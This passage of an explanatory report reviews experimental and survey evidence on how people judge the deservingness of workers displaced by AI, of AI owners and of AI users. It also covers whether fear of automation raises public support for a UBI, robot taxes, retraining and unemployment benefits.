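### An accountant and a first-time jobseeker

Ruth is a 52-year-old accountant who has paid taxes and social insurance contributions for thirty years. Her firm has just replaced her with an AI system. Leo is 22 and has never found a job, because the firms he applies to now use AI for the work they used to give beginners. Both are applying for jobs.

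Ruth clearly had no control over losing her job. Leo isn't to blame either, but that is harder to see because no employer ever dismissed him. People who think there are plenty of jobs may assume he is too picky. Ruth is far ahead on reciprocity because she has thirty years of contributions and Leo has none. If they belong to the same national and ethnic group, identity doesn't separate them, although both the Spanish and the American respondents favoured older workers. Attitude probably makes little difference, unless people expect Leo to be more grateful because he hasn't paid in.

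It is less clear which of them needs help more. Ruth's income has collapsed, and she may have a mortgage and two teenagers, but she may also have savings, and some people will think that with her degree she can look after herself. Leo has never had an income and has no savings, but he may be able to live with his parents. Most people today would probably put Ruth first, largely because of her contributions and the obvious reason for her unemployment.

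We can't meaningfully check this by adding up the published effects, such as 20 points to Ruth because technology took her job, another 20 or so because she is older, and minus 10 for her degree. The Spanish figure for technology compares a displaced worker with an unproductive one, and Leo did not lose a job. The degree figure comes from Americans choosing between two people who had both earned $60,000. Other experiments measured a percentage of former pay or a score out of ten, which can't be converted into a chance of selection.

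Effects measured on the same scale can still overlap. If a survey doesn't mention a worker's savings, respondents may guess them from age or education, so the effects of age and education may shrink when savings are stated. Adding effects from surveys that left out different facts could therefore count the same guess twice.

There is also very little evidence about people like Leo. Every candidate in the Spanish and American conjoint experiments had lost a job, and Knotz and colleagues' experiments left out people who had never paid in.

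The comparison between Ruth and Leo would change if jobs became scarce. Suppose 100 people are out of work, with 90 looking for a job and 10 not looking. If each of the 90 job seekers has a 30% chance of finding work each month, only about one will still be unemployed after a year. Ten of the eleven people left won't have been looking, so anyone who suspects the long-term unemployed of not trying will usually be right. If the monthly chance is 3%, about 62 of the job seekers will still be unemployed after a year. Only 10 of the 72 people left, or 14%, won't have been looking, so the same suspicion will usually be wrong.

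Counting applications wouldn't separate Ruth and Leo either, if both had to send them to keep their benefits.

Past contributions lose their meaning more slowly. When jobs are plentiful, a 42-year-old who has never paid in has probably made choices that explain it. If jobs stay scarce for twenty years, Leo will be 42 with no contributions, and so will most people his age. His record will show when he was born and almost nothing about how willing he was to work. It will still distinguish him from Ruth, but by then she will be 72 and probably drawing a pension, and hardly anyone of working age will have a long record to be judged by.

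Voters may not adjust their judgements that quickly, and in the meantime a benefit reserved for workers displaced by AI would widen the gap between Ruth and Leo. Ruth could claim it if she could prove why she lost her job, but Leo would not qualify. The United States set a similar restriction more than sixty years ago when it created Trade Adjustment Assistance for people displaced by trade. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. People seem just as willing to help workers who lost their jobs in other ways that weren't their fault, so lawmakers have little reason, as far as public opinion goes, to repeat the restriction for AI.

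## Do people think the owners of AI deserve what it earns?

Any money for Ruth and Leo has to come from somebody, and a government that wants to replace lost wages will probably have to tax the owners of AI companies or take a stake in what they own. Voters should find that easier to accept if they think the owners didn't earn all their gains. There seems to be no experiment in which people divide real money between the owner of an AI company and a worker it displaced, but economists have studied how people treat other kinds of earned and unearned income.

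### Two workers and six dollars

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, compared Americans with Norwegians using a spectator experiment, in which an uninvolved person decides how to divide real earnings between two others. They hired 1,334 people on an online labour market to do short tasks and paired them. One worker in each pair was provisionally paid $6 and the other nothing. A spectator could keep that split or move some or all of the money, and the workers received whatever the spectator decided. Each of the 1,000 spectators in each country made one decision.

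Some spectators learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had done better at the task. Among Americans, 54% divided the money equally after a lottery, but 15% did so when the winner had done better. Among Norwegians, the figures were 78% and 36%.

A third group also heard about a lottery, but every dollar they gave the loser cost the winner two. An equal split therefore left each worker with $2 and destroyed a third of the money. This loss barely changed people's choices, and 58% of Americans and 76% of Norwegians still split the money equally.

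The first two cases are enough to define three views of fairness.

| View | If the winner performed better | If the winner was lucky | Share in US | Share in Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Splits the money equally | Splits the money equally | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | Gives the winner more | Splits the money equally | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian | Leaves the winner all $6 | Leaves the winner all $6 | 29.4% | 13.8% |
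| None of these | | | 17.8% | 8.1% |

These are estimates for each country as a whole, because nobody can classify a spectator who saw only one case. Most of the unclassified Americans seem to let a lottery winner keep more than half of the money but not all of it.

Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, had 1,975 Americans decide both cases, so individuals could be classified. About 50% were meritocrats, 12% egalitarians and only 5% libertarians, perhaps partly because people now had to leave the money alone in both cases to count as libertarians. The remaining third fitted none of these types.

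Harrs and Sterba also asked about real policies, such as more generous unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Egalitarians were the most supportive and libertarians the least. Meritocrats fell in between on average, but their answers depended heavily on what they thought causes inequality. Those who thought it was mostly luck were as supportive as egalitarians, and those who thought it was mostly merit were at least as opposed as libertarians. The same pattern appeared among 10,366 people in five European countries. If it extends to AI, meritocrats, the largest group of voters, could support or oppose redistribution depending on whether they think AI's owners got rich through luck or merit.

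That may not be true everywhere. *Fairness Across the World* (2026) extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, who disagreed mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Norwegians left the least inequality between the workers and Chinese people left the most. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* (2026) reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. *Meritocracy as a WEIRD Phenomenon* uses international surveys to argue that meritocratic preferences are found mainly in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Evidence that AI fortunes owe a lot to luck might therefore persuade many Norwegians to support redistribution, but far fewer people in China or India.

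### From six dollars to an AI fortune

Applying these results to AI takes some guesswork. The prize was $6, while the founders of an AI company may be worth billions. Both workers had done the same job, and neither had invested money, hired anyone or owned a machine. The spectators also knew exactly why one worker got the prize, whereas voters rarely know exactly why one person is richer than another.

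The small prizes in experiments may be the least of these problems. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that high stakes didn't significantly change the fairness views people expressed, although no experimenter can offer anything close to a billion dollars. Spectators' choices also matched their politics, since in both the US and Norway those who left more inequality between the two workers were more likely to oppose equalising incomes in society.

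People's views on pay for work may not carry over to income from capital, which makes capital the harder case. Someone who thinks the faster of two typists deserves a $6 payment may or may not think the owner of a typing machine would deserve it. Voters also don't know how much of an AI fortune came from luck, so it matters how well they can estimate this.

### Why head starts look like merit

A successful founder has usually worked hard and also had some lucky advantages, such as getting scarce computer chips early. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bill Gates, who was famous for working through weekends but also went to one of the few high schools with unlimited access to a programming terminal.

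In an experiment on how people judge mixtures of luck and performance, 2,400 workers competed in pairs for a prize, and 1,170 Americans decided how much of it to give the loser. In one version, there was some chance that a coin flip picked the winner, and otherwise the worker who completed more tasks won. In the other, each worker's score was the number of tasks they completed times a randomly chosen multiplier, and the higher score won. On average, the Americans gave the loser 27.6% of the prize when luck came from a coin flip and 23.3% when it came from the multipliers.

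This small gap seems to come from a mistake that people could also easily make about AI companies. Most workers completed similar numbers of tasks, so even a slight advantage often decided the contest. If Ana completes 20 tasks and Ben completes 21, a multiplier of 1.1 gives Ana 22 points and the prize. Spectators mostly missed this and moved a little more money for each increase in the winner's advantage, as though a small advantage could have only a small effect.

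A simple version of Preuss and colleagues' model shows why this reduces redistribution. Suppose a spectator thinks the better worker should get 80% of the money and the worse worker 20%, but can't see who was better. If *p* is the probability that the winner was the better worker, the spectator should give the loser *p* × 20% + (1 − *p*) × 80%. A spectator who thinks *p* is 90% gives the loser 26%. If *p* is really 70%, the loser should have got 38%.

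When Preuss and colleagues told spectators how likely it was that the better worker had won, the gap between the two versions shrank significantly. Nobody can calculate that probability for an AI company, so if people make the same mistake about its owners, they will give the owners too much credit. Andre (2021) found that people also don't correct for unequal circumstances that affected how hard somebody worked, because they can't be sure how hard that person would have worked under equal ones.

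Preuss and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhattacharya and Mollerstrom in which spectators accepted more inequality when luck determined who was allowed to work than when it determined the payments directly. Voters might likewise agree that someone was unlucky to miss out on a job and still feel that whoever got the job has a better claim to the money.

### Gains from somebody else's work

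Many people who profit from AI don't build it. They own shares, which they may have bought or inherited. Günther and Freyer argue in *Passive Inequality and the Dilemma of Meritocracy* that income from other people's work creates a dilemma for meritocrats. If a woman earns a fortune and gives it to her son, taking it away interferes with her right to spend what she earned, but letting him keep it makes him richer than other people although he did nothing to earn it.

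In one experiment, 543 Americans decided how to divide $10 between two other people. They removed about 80% of the initial gap when luck had caused it, but only about 5% when it reflected the two people's own effort and 8% when it reflected the effort of a real-life friend of each. Suppose one friend completed eight tasks and the other completed two, so that the money started out as $8 and $2. Removing 8% of the gap would leave a difference of about $5.50. If the same split had come from a random draw, removing 80% would leave a difference of $1.20. The results hardly varied with age, gender or politics.

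This is only limited evidence that people would let the children of AI founders keep their inheritance, because Günther and Freyer didn't design the experiment to study inheritance, the sums were small, and the workers didn't choose to give anything away. The friendship also seems to matter a lot, because two earlier studies in which the worker and the recipient were strangers got results much closer to those for luck. People who buy shares in an AI company usually lack the personal tie to its engineers that an heir has to the person who made the money, although they have at least risked some money of their own.

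### How future executives judge

The general public's views may count for less than those of people who run companies and lobby governments. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, repeated the $6 experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University and compared the students' choices with those of four representative samples of Americans. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the difference between their incomes divided by the total. It is 0 if both get the same and 1 if one gets everything.

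When a coin flip had picked the winner, the students left an average Gini of 0.43, a split of about $4.30 and $1.70, while the public left 0.29, or about $3.90 and $2.10. When performance had picked the winner, the Ginis were 0.61 and 0.57, so the two groups disagreed mostly about luck. The students also cared more about waste. If half of any money they moved was lost, the Gini they left after a coin flip rose by 0.21, whereas studies of the public usually find no clear response to such a loss.

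By the usual definitions, only 23% of the students were meritocrats, and 44% fitted none of the three types. Many of that 44% gave the loser more after a coin flip than after a contest of performance, but still gave the lucky winner the larger share. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report in *Attitudes to inequality* that richer people tend to be more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country. The two findings may be compatible, since most of the students distinguished luck from merit to some extent but let luck count for more than a strict meritocrat would.

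Most voters could therefore see a tax on AI profits as fair while executives oppose it, because executives may think that lucky winners should keep some of their winnings and that the tax would do too much economic damage. This assumes that the people who run AI companies think like students at one business school, which Preuss and colleagues didn't test.

### Does work done with AI count as earned?

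In the experiments so far, workers did the tasks themselves. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) studied reactions to people who let a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, do a task for them.

Workers counted emojis in five pictures and earned a bonus of 20p for each correct answer. Some could click a button to see an AI model's answer, which was always right. Then 491 British people each received 40p, which they could keep or spend on destroying the workers' bonuses. Nobody gained anything from the destruction. Every penny spent destroyed 5p, so 20p was enough to wipe out a full bonus of £1.

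All the workers whom participants judged had earned the full £1 bonus. On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used the model for all five pictures, and 14% for those who had used it for one. Workers with no access to the model lost about 10%, so some participants apparently destroy other people's money without much reason. Half of the participants took 20% or less from the heaviest users, so a harsher minority pulled up the average. Workers who only said they hadn't used the model lost 11.5%, slightly more than the 9.7% lost by workers whom participants could see hadn't used it.

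At least some people see gains made with a machine as less than fully earned, even when the rules allow its use. Applying this to AI companies requires a further inference, because the workers in the study used AI but didn't own it. Participants who rated AI users as lazier also destroyed more of those users' money. Someone who clicks a button to avoid counting emojis can look lazy. An entrepreneur who spent ten years building the model wouldn't, though a shareholder who only collects dividends might. The disapproval may also fade as AI becomes ordinary, since participants who often used language models themselves punished heavy use less severely.

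Vesely and Amaris (2025) found a weaker effect in *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, which asked 750 people to choose between income distributions. People preferred somewhat more equal incomes if the initial differences were due to AI, but the researchers describe the shift as "not dramatic". The kind of work may matter too. Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2025) designed a spectator experiment to test this in *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work*. They expected people to accept AI as a tool for counting zeros in a table, but to see it as a form of cheating for writing a children's story.

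### A gift or an owner's share?

Supporters of a citizens' dividend can argue that AI's owners didn't supply everything that produces the income, without having to show that the owners are lazy or lucky. Companies train language models on text, pictures and computer code that millions of people made, and the methods build on decades of research, much of which taxpayers funded. If part of what AI earns is a return on things the public made or inherited, a payment to everyone is an owner's share rather than a gift. Alaska's annual payment to residents from its oil wealth has a similar justification.

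This argument has two versions, which imply different payments. If companies owe people for their data, those who contributed more should get more. A programmer who published thousands of lines of code would have a larger claim than someone who never went online, and a Brazilian novelist would have as good a claim on an American company as an American novelist. If the claim rests on humanity's shared knowledge, equal shares make more sense, because nobody alive created more than a small part of it. The economist Herbert Simon took the second view in 2000, suggesting that social capital, which includes shared knowledge and institutions, produces about 90% of income in rich countries.

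One objection to giving the public a share of AI's earnings is that people often profit from common knowledge without owing anyone a share. A novelist who learned to write by reading library books doesn't pay the library out of her royalties, and her reading left the books there for everyone else. A defender of the public's claim could answer that AI is different because it competes with the people whose work it learned from. But it would still be hard to say how large the public's share should be, because producing a model takes both the training data and the company's engineers and computers.

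Polls about public ownership of AI are more direct evidence of whether voters accept this reasoning, but Günther and Freyer's results are also suggestive. The spectators in their study didn't much mind that the recipients had done nothing, as long as a friend had done the work. If people feel the same way about earlier generations, they might accept a dividend as an inheritance from them. This is speculative, because an ancestor's contribution to science is much harder to picture than a friend doing a task.

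### Why pay people who could work?

Even if AI's owners don't deserve all of its earnings, it doesn't follow that people who choose not to work deserve a share. Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025), in *What do people value in equality?*, review research on support for redistribution and conclude that the effort of the poor matters most, to rich and poor people alike. Philosophers raise a similar complaint against unconditional income, the reciprocity objection, that people who could work but don't would be living off those who do. John Rawls, for example, held that people who surf all day at Malibu have no claim on public money.

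The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defended the surfers, most fully in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He argued that much of what people earn depends on assets that nobody alive created or earned, such as land and inherited technology, and that everyone has an equal claim to these. Suppose a man and a woman each own half of an island. He wants to farm all of it, while she would rather lie on the beach. If she lets him farm her half, she can fairly charge him rent. She then lives without working, but he is paying for the use of her land, and he keeps what his labour adds.

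Van Parijs extended this argument to jobs. When there aren't enough jobs, a good job is a scarce asset, and the people who have one earn more than they would if everyone could compete for it. He proposed taxing that extra income and sharing the revenue equally. Critics such as the philosopher Gijs van Donselaar reply that someone with no wish to farm shouldn't be able to profit from land just because somebody else needs it.

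Large-scale automation would strengthen Van Parijs's case, because the more income comes from machines, the less people without jobs live off other people's labour. But some people would still have to work as nurses or plumbers, and they could resent paying for neighbours who don't work. The source of the money would matter to them, because a dividend from a public stake in AI companies needn't take anything out of a nurse's wages, while a UBI funded by income tax would.

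It is also unclear whether voters would treat a dividend as the recipient's own property. In Knotz and colleagues' experiments, every claimant had paid contributions, but respondents still chose lower benefits for those who weren't looking for work. If voters think people own their benefit, they may therefore demand less effort from them, but still demand some.

### What founders and investors can say

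Van Parijs's argument applies only to unearned assets, and AI's owners can reply that they earned much of what they have. Founders worked long hours, and investors risked their money on chips and salaries. Many people seem open to this argument. Günther and Freyer cite earlier experiments in which people accepted inequality that resulted from effort, investment decisions or risk-taking.

A fortune made from a risky investment can also look less deserved than it is, because the public mostly sees the winners. Suppose ten people each invest $1 million in a different AI company. Nine lose everything and the tenth gets back $15 million. Her $14 million profit looks like a windfall, but the ten investors together made only $5 million. If the government took half of her profit and gave the others nothing for their losses, the group would lose $2 million overall, and people like them would have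 little reason to invest again.

The risk investors take justifies a return high enough to persuade them to take it, which could be much less than the most successful owners receive. It is a weak justification for the returns of someone who inherited shares, or who bought them once the company's success was fairly safe. Few people had the chance to invest in a leading AI company while it was small. That chance was a lucky opportunity, much like the multipliers in Preuss and colleagues' experiment, so the public may well underestimate how much it contributed to the owners' wealth.

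## Does fear or experience of job loss raise demand for redistribution?

People who fear for their jobs want more from the government on average, but how much more depends heavily on the policy. They have a selfish reason to want more redistribution, since they may soon be receiving benefits instead of paying for them. If AI threatens enough jobs, voters might therefore demand support for displaced workers whatever they think of AI's owners or of people out of work. The evidence only partly supports this prediction. Experiments that change people's beliefs about automation often don't change their policy preferences.

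### Risky jobs and worried workers

The first evidence supported the self-interest prediction. *Preferred policy responses to technological change* (Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues, 2022) credits Thewissen and Rueda (2019) with pioneering this research and finding that people at higher risk of automation wanted more redistribution. Researchers have usually inferred this risk from a person's occupation, often by scoring how routine its tasks are, so a payroll clerk would score high and a physiotherapist low.

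Dermont and Weisstanner (2020) applied such a score to European survey data and got a more awkward result. *They're Coming for You!* (Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson) reports that people in routine jobs were again more supportive of redistribution but no more likely to support a UBI.

The two findings are compatible, because a UBI is a poor form of insurance for most people with a job. Suppose a worker earns €3,000 a month and would get €1,800 a month in unemployment benefit if she were laid off. Replacing that benefit with a UBI of €800 would leave her €1,000 a month worse off while she was unemployed, and much of the spending would go to people whose jobs were safe. She could sensibly want better unemployment insurance and have no interest in a UBI.

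Another possibility is that workers in risky occupations don't know they are at risk. Haglin and colleagues surveyed 3,600 Americans on an online work platform in November 2019 and asked how likely they thought it was that a machine would replace them. Experts' ratings of how easily machines could do the respondents' jobs, together with whether respondents were freelance or self-employed, explained only 0.3% of the variation in their answers. Workers can't act on a risk they haven't noticed, so studies that infer risk from occupation could easily miss an effect of fear.

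Fear of job loss was associated with support for a UBI in that survey, but mainly among Republicans. Republicans who thought a machine would probably take their job were somewhat more favourable than other Republicans, while Democrats tended to like the idea whether or not they felt threatened. The sample wasn't nationally representative, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

Since AI can also do work that isn't routine, more recent studies tend to ask people directly whether they expect to lose their jobs.

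### Who fears AI, and what they want done

For its 2024 *Risks that Matter* survey, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries how likely an AI tool such as ChatGPT was to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. Of those who gave an opinion, about 35% thought it likely or very likely. The share was similar at every level of education, but across countries it ranged from about 20% in Estonia and Austria to more than 50% in Turkey and South Korea.

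The OECD also asked about policies to address the effects of new technology on work. The figures below adjust for education, income, age, sex and how secure people's employment contracts were.

| Policy | Support among people who think AI is likely to take their job | Support among people who think it unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | About 60% | About 47% |
| UBI | About 55% | About 50% |
| More generous unemployment benefits | Nearly half | Nearly half, but slightly lower |
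| Retraining | About 53% | More than 60% |

Fear of job loss is clearly associated with support for a robot tax, but much less with support for policies that would pay displaced workers. Compared with people who don't fear job loss, support among those who do is about 13 points higher for the tax, 5 points higher for a UBI, and higher by a still smaller margin for unemployment benefits.

Retraining is the exception, because people who might need it like it less than people who probably won't. Busemeyer and colleagues, who found the same pattern in the OECD's 2020 survey, suggest that threatened workers have good reason to be wary. A cash benefit is certain, but a course may not lead to a job, and some employers even see having attended a training programme as a bad sign. Much of retraining's popularity in most polls may therefore come from people who don't expect to have to do it.

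Busemeyer and colleagues also found that workers who felt at risk, including graduates and high earners, were more supportive of "compensation and protection". They think this could form the basis of a cross-class alliance, since fear of technology is nearly as common among graduates as among everyone else. However, their measure combined unemployment benefits and UBI with robot taxes and shorter working hours, and the separate figures for 2024 suggest that such an alliance would agree more readily on taxing machines than on giving people cash.

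Fear also makes less difference where the state already spends a lot. In countries with high public social spending, people who felt threatened by AI were less inclined to support expanding unemployment benefits or introducing a UBI than similar people in low-spending countries, and this may be because they already felt well enough protected. Threatened workers' support for robot taxes was about equally high everywhere, perhaps because social spending doesn't prevent employers from automating jobs.

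### The same fear, two different remedies

Respondents who thought that many welfare recipients don't deserve their benefits were more likely to support robot taxes and retraining, and less likely to support a UBI or better unemployment benefits. This fits the research on deservingness, since retraining and robot taxes keep people in work, while cash benefits let them live without it.

People who wanted the government to do more for economic security were also more favourable to all four policies. Their odds of supporting better unemployment benefits were about 2.5 times as high as other people's. If 40% of other people supported better benefits, for example, about 62% of those who wanted the government to do more would support them.

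Poorer respondents were more likely to favour a UBI and better unemployment benefits, while richer respondents were more likely to favour retraining. Support for robot taxes had no clear relationship with income.

A robot tax can therefore appeal to people who agree on little else. An office worker who thinks most benefit claimants are idle may support one because it protects her job, while her unemployed neighbour may support one because he hopes to receive the money. But they would probably disagree about how the government should spend the revenue. Respondents could approve of every policy in the survey, so they never had to make that choice.

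### Worrying about oneself and worrying about everyone

People can want the government to act without feeling threatened themselves. *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025) surveyed 1,035 Australians about how they expected technology to affect work in general. Those who expected it to replace jobs were more supportive of a basic income, taxes on technology companies, and investment in education and training, but not of limits on working hours.

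Australian respondents who were worried were more supportive of training than others, whereas worried respondents in the OECD surveys were less supportive. This is probably because the Australians were thinking about the workforce, while the OECD respondents were thinking about their own prospects. Someone can want the country to retrain its workers and still doubt that a course would help them much personally.

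In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the US and Germany, asking separately about worries over their own risk of unemployment, unemployment in general and inequality. Each worry was associated with demand for more government support, even among people with similar jobs and political views. The link with people's own risk was stronger in the US, where the safety net is weaker, but it wasn't large. Americans whose fear for their own jobs was one standard deviation higher wanted, on average, 0.14 standard deviations more redistribution.

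### Telling people their jobs are at risk

Surveys like these can't establish that fear of job loss raises demand for redistribution. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022) tested this by giving people new information about their own occupations. In spring 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers and jobseekers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was about 35%.

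A random half of the sample then saw the average answer that people in their occupation had given to the same question in an earlier survey. A figure of 45% was bad news for someone who had said 20% and good news for someone who had said 70%. Some respondents heard that the number came from economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in jobs like theirs, but the stated source made little difference.

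Bad news raised demand for redistribution. People whose figure was at least 50 points above their own guess wanted an average income tax rate about four percentage points higher than people who saw no figure. They also wanted a much larger UBI, roughly twice as large on Golin and Rauh's measure, though that measure is very sensitive to people who would otherwise have chosen little or nothing. Good news had no clear effect on demand for redistribution, but it seemed to lower support for spending on training and on the poor when the difference between the figure and the guess was large.

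Bad news also made people more interested in joining a union, but it didn't make them more willing to retrain or change occupation. So they seemed to want protection for the job they had, or money if they lost it.

The experimental effect was much smaller than the correlation would suggest. Other things being equal, people certain they would lose their job scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on an index of support for redistribution than people who saw no risk. In the experiment, seeing a figure 100 points above their own guess raised people's scores by only 0.22 standard deviations.

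How much of the correlation is spurious depends on how far people moved from their own guess towards the number on the screen. People rarely adopt a stranger's estimate in full. If they moved a quarter of the way, a gap of 100 points would change their belief by 25 points, and the correlation would predict the effect of 0.22. If they moved all the way, three quarters of the correlation would have to come from something else. The spurious share is probably somewhere between zero and three quarters.

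### Telling people about automation in general

Arntz and colleagues tried to reassure people instead. In early 2019, a randomly chosen group in their survey read that new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them, and that a study of several countries had found no overall loss of employment from robots. This reduced worry about rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations, but average demand for government support didn't change.

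Responses varied with people's prior beliefs. Those who already thought that technology would make human work more valuable became less supportive of government help, those who expected little change became somewhat more supportive, and pessimists didn't react. Arntz and colleagues suggest that reassurance can have opposing effects, because it makes help seem less necessary but may also make the problem seem small enough for a government to solve. The reassurance also barely changed people's fears about their own jobs, where self-interest should matter most.

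A follow-up survey of the Americans a month later is weak evidence on whether the reassurance lasted, because people who had read nothing about jobs had also become less worried. Between the two surveys, the comedian John Oliver had devoted an episode of his popular television show to automation, with much the same message, and we can't tell how many respondents had watched it.

In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) looked at whether learning about the benefits of automation changes people's minds. They surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US in March 2022. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing labour-saving technology. One group learned only that workers would lose jobs and pay. A second learned in general terms that the firm would cut some jobs and create others, and might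 lower its prices. A third saw specific numbers for jobs, wages and prices.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group rated the fairness of the firm's decision 3.2 on average, the second 3.7 and the third 3.4. Prices had the largest effect. In the third group, the decision scored about 3.5 when the product became 50% cheaper and 3.2 when its price stayed the same. None of this affected which policies people supported. All three groups liked retraining best, and support for a basic income, a job guarantee or a tax on automation was about the same in each.

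People can therefore think better of a firm that automates without wanting any less help for the workers it lays off. But the experiment doesn't show that automation has no effect on demand for redistribution, because every group read about automation. Magistro and colleagues mention other experiments that come closer to testing this, and most of those also found no average effect on policy preferences. One exception, by Jeffrey (2021), used politicised language about automation. It made people more likely to think the resulting inequality would be unfair, and that belief raised support for redistribution. Fear of automation may affect what people demand only after someone persuades them that the outcome is unfair.

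### Why surveys and experiments disagree

Fear and policy preferences can be correlated because both depend on something else, such as temperament. Suppose a country has 100 anxious people and 100 calm ones. Sixty of the anxious people fear for their jobs, as do 20 of the calm ones. Sixty percent of anxious people and 40% of calm people support a UBI, and these rates are the same whether or not they fear for their jobs. Then 55% of the people who fear for their jobs support a UBI, compared with 47% of those who don't, although fear has no effect on anyone's opinion. That gap is larger than the one in the OECD survey. Researchers can adjust for age and income, but few surveys measure how anxious people are.

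Support for redistribution can also make people more likely to report fear of job loss. Someone who has long wanted to tax technology companies may be quicker to say that AI threatens her job.

Experiments avoid both problems, but they can understate the effect of fear. A short text is a weak substitute for a real threat, and some experiments change beliefs about something other than the respondent's own job. Arntz and colleagues mostly changed beliefs about the economy, and Magistro and colleagues described a firm that the respondents didn't work for. Golin and Rauh's experiment, which gave people numbers about their own line of work, comes closest to testing self-interest, and it found an effect. Fear for one's own job probably does raise demand for redistribution, but by less than a simple comparison of worried and unworried people implies.

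### Losing more than a wage

Fear of job loss doesn't always lead people to demand money, perhaps partly because they would lose more than money. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. The Indian respondents were mostly graduates, so they don't represent the country's workforce.

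Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most about having a job. About 33% cared most about purpose, learning or contributing to society, 26% about pay and benefits, 23% about the company of other people and 17% about status. The proportions were similar among rich and poor workers and in manual and office jobs. These percentages depend somewhat on how Jacobs broke ties. Many people rated pay and something else equally highly, and Jacobs usually placed them in a group other than pay.

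Workers in the survey then considered hypothetical offers of a guaranteed income if they left their jobs, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. Slightly more than half would have left for 80% and about three quarters for their full salary, but 20% refused even the highest offer. Refusals were most common among people who worked for purpose, at 23%, compared with 14% of those who worked mainly for pay. Refusing a hypothetical offer is easier than refusing real money, however. Workers in the survey could also keep their jobs by refusing, which isn't possible for someone whose employer replaces them with AI.

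Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept a lower guaranteed income to leave their jobs. Perhaps a guaranteed income appeals more to workers who expect to lose their salaries anyway, though pessimists may just ask for less.

The political results depend on the type of fear. People who thought AI would take their own job were less gloomy about its effect on politics than people who did not. Many of them seem to have been optimists about AI. Among workers who expected AI to replace them, about half of those who valued purpose, company or status thought it would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay.

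Workers who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry were much more negative about AI's effect on politics, and the difference was largest among people who valued something other than pay. In the UK, the only country where Jacobs measured support for redistribution, workers with this expectation held more left-wing economic views, both among those who worked for purpose and among those who worked for pay. People who worked for pay were the furthest left to begin with.

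Jacobs argues that this could help explain why generous welfare states don't seem to have stopped workers hurt by technology from turning to populist parties. If those workers are angry about losing their standing or their sense of purpose, a larger benefit won't necessarily win them back. The survey only partly supports this explanation. Fear of losing one's own job to AI was not clearly linked to voting for a right-wing or populist party in any of the four groups, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether AI changed anybody's politics.

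### When the jobs really went

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who still have work. Arntz and colleagues did find that people who had been unemployed wanted more government intervention, and Magistro and colleagues cite research by Margalit (2013) suggesting that economic shocks raise support for welfare spending. Neither finding is specific to automation.

The COVID-19 pandemic is the nearest case of sudden mass job loss. In early autumn 2020, the OECD ran a survey in 24 countries that included the questions about technology that Busemeyer and colleagues analysed. Majorities of respondents supported a UBI that would cover essential living costs, more generous public benefits, and limits on working hours so that more people could share the available work. Investment in education and training was even more popular.

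It is hard to say how much of this support came from the pandemic. The OECD first asked these questions in 2020, so it has no earlier figures for comparison, and the questions were about coping with technology rather than with the virus. The surveys suggest that support for a UBI didn't collapse afterwards. In 2024 it was still about 50% among people who felt safe from AI and 55% among those who didn't. The comparison is rough because the surveys didn't cover all the same countries and the later figures are statistically adjusted.

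Weisstanner (2022) found that Europeans were still divided over UBI, even though the pandemic had revived interest in it. Existing safety nets evidently still affected what people wanted from government during the crisis. In the 2020 survey, support for cash benefits and similar protections was lowest in countries with large welfare states, such as Denmark and Norway, and highest in countries such as Chile and Turkey.

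The pandemic probably makes a political response to AI look easier than it would be. Whole industries closed within weeks, and Americans blamed recipients of pandemic aid less than ordinary claimants. Governments could also call the payments temporary and borrow to fund them. If AI displaces people through slow hiring and small rounds of layoffs, most voters will still have jobs at any given time, and many may not know anyone who has lost one to AI. A permanent income for the displaced would also need permanent funding, so people still working would notice the cost.

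However, permanent displacement could produce stronger demand because more people would have a lasting personal stake in support. Workers who returned to their jobs after the lockdowns no longer had such a stake in emergency cash. People whose occupations had disappeared would keep theirs for as long as they were out of work, and each new round of displacement would add to their number. The political effect would depend on whether they voted. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, worse news about automation made people somewhat more likely to say they would not vote at the next election.

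## Would people rather have a guaranteed job, a guaranteed income or a share of AI profits?

When pollsters make people choose between a guaranteed job and a guaranteed income, more people usually choose the job. But many support both if they don't have to choose, and most Americans also like the idea of the public getting a share of what AI companies own or earn. Politicians can therefore find a poll that supports almost any plan for displaced workers.

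### Choosing between a job and a cheque

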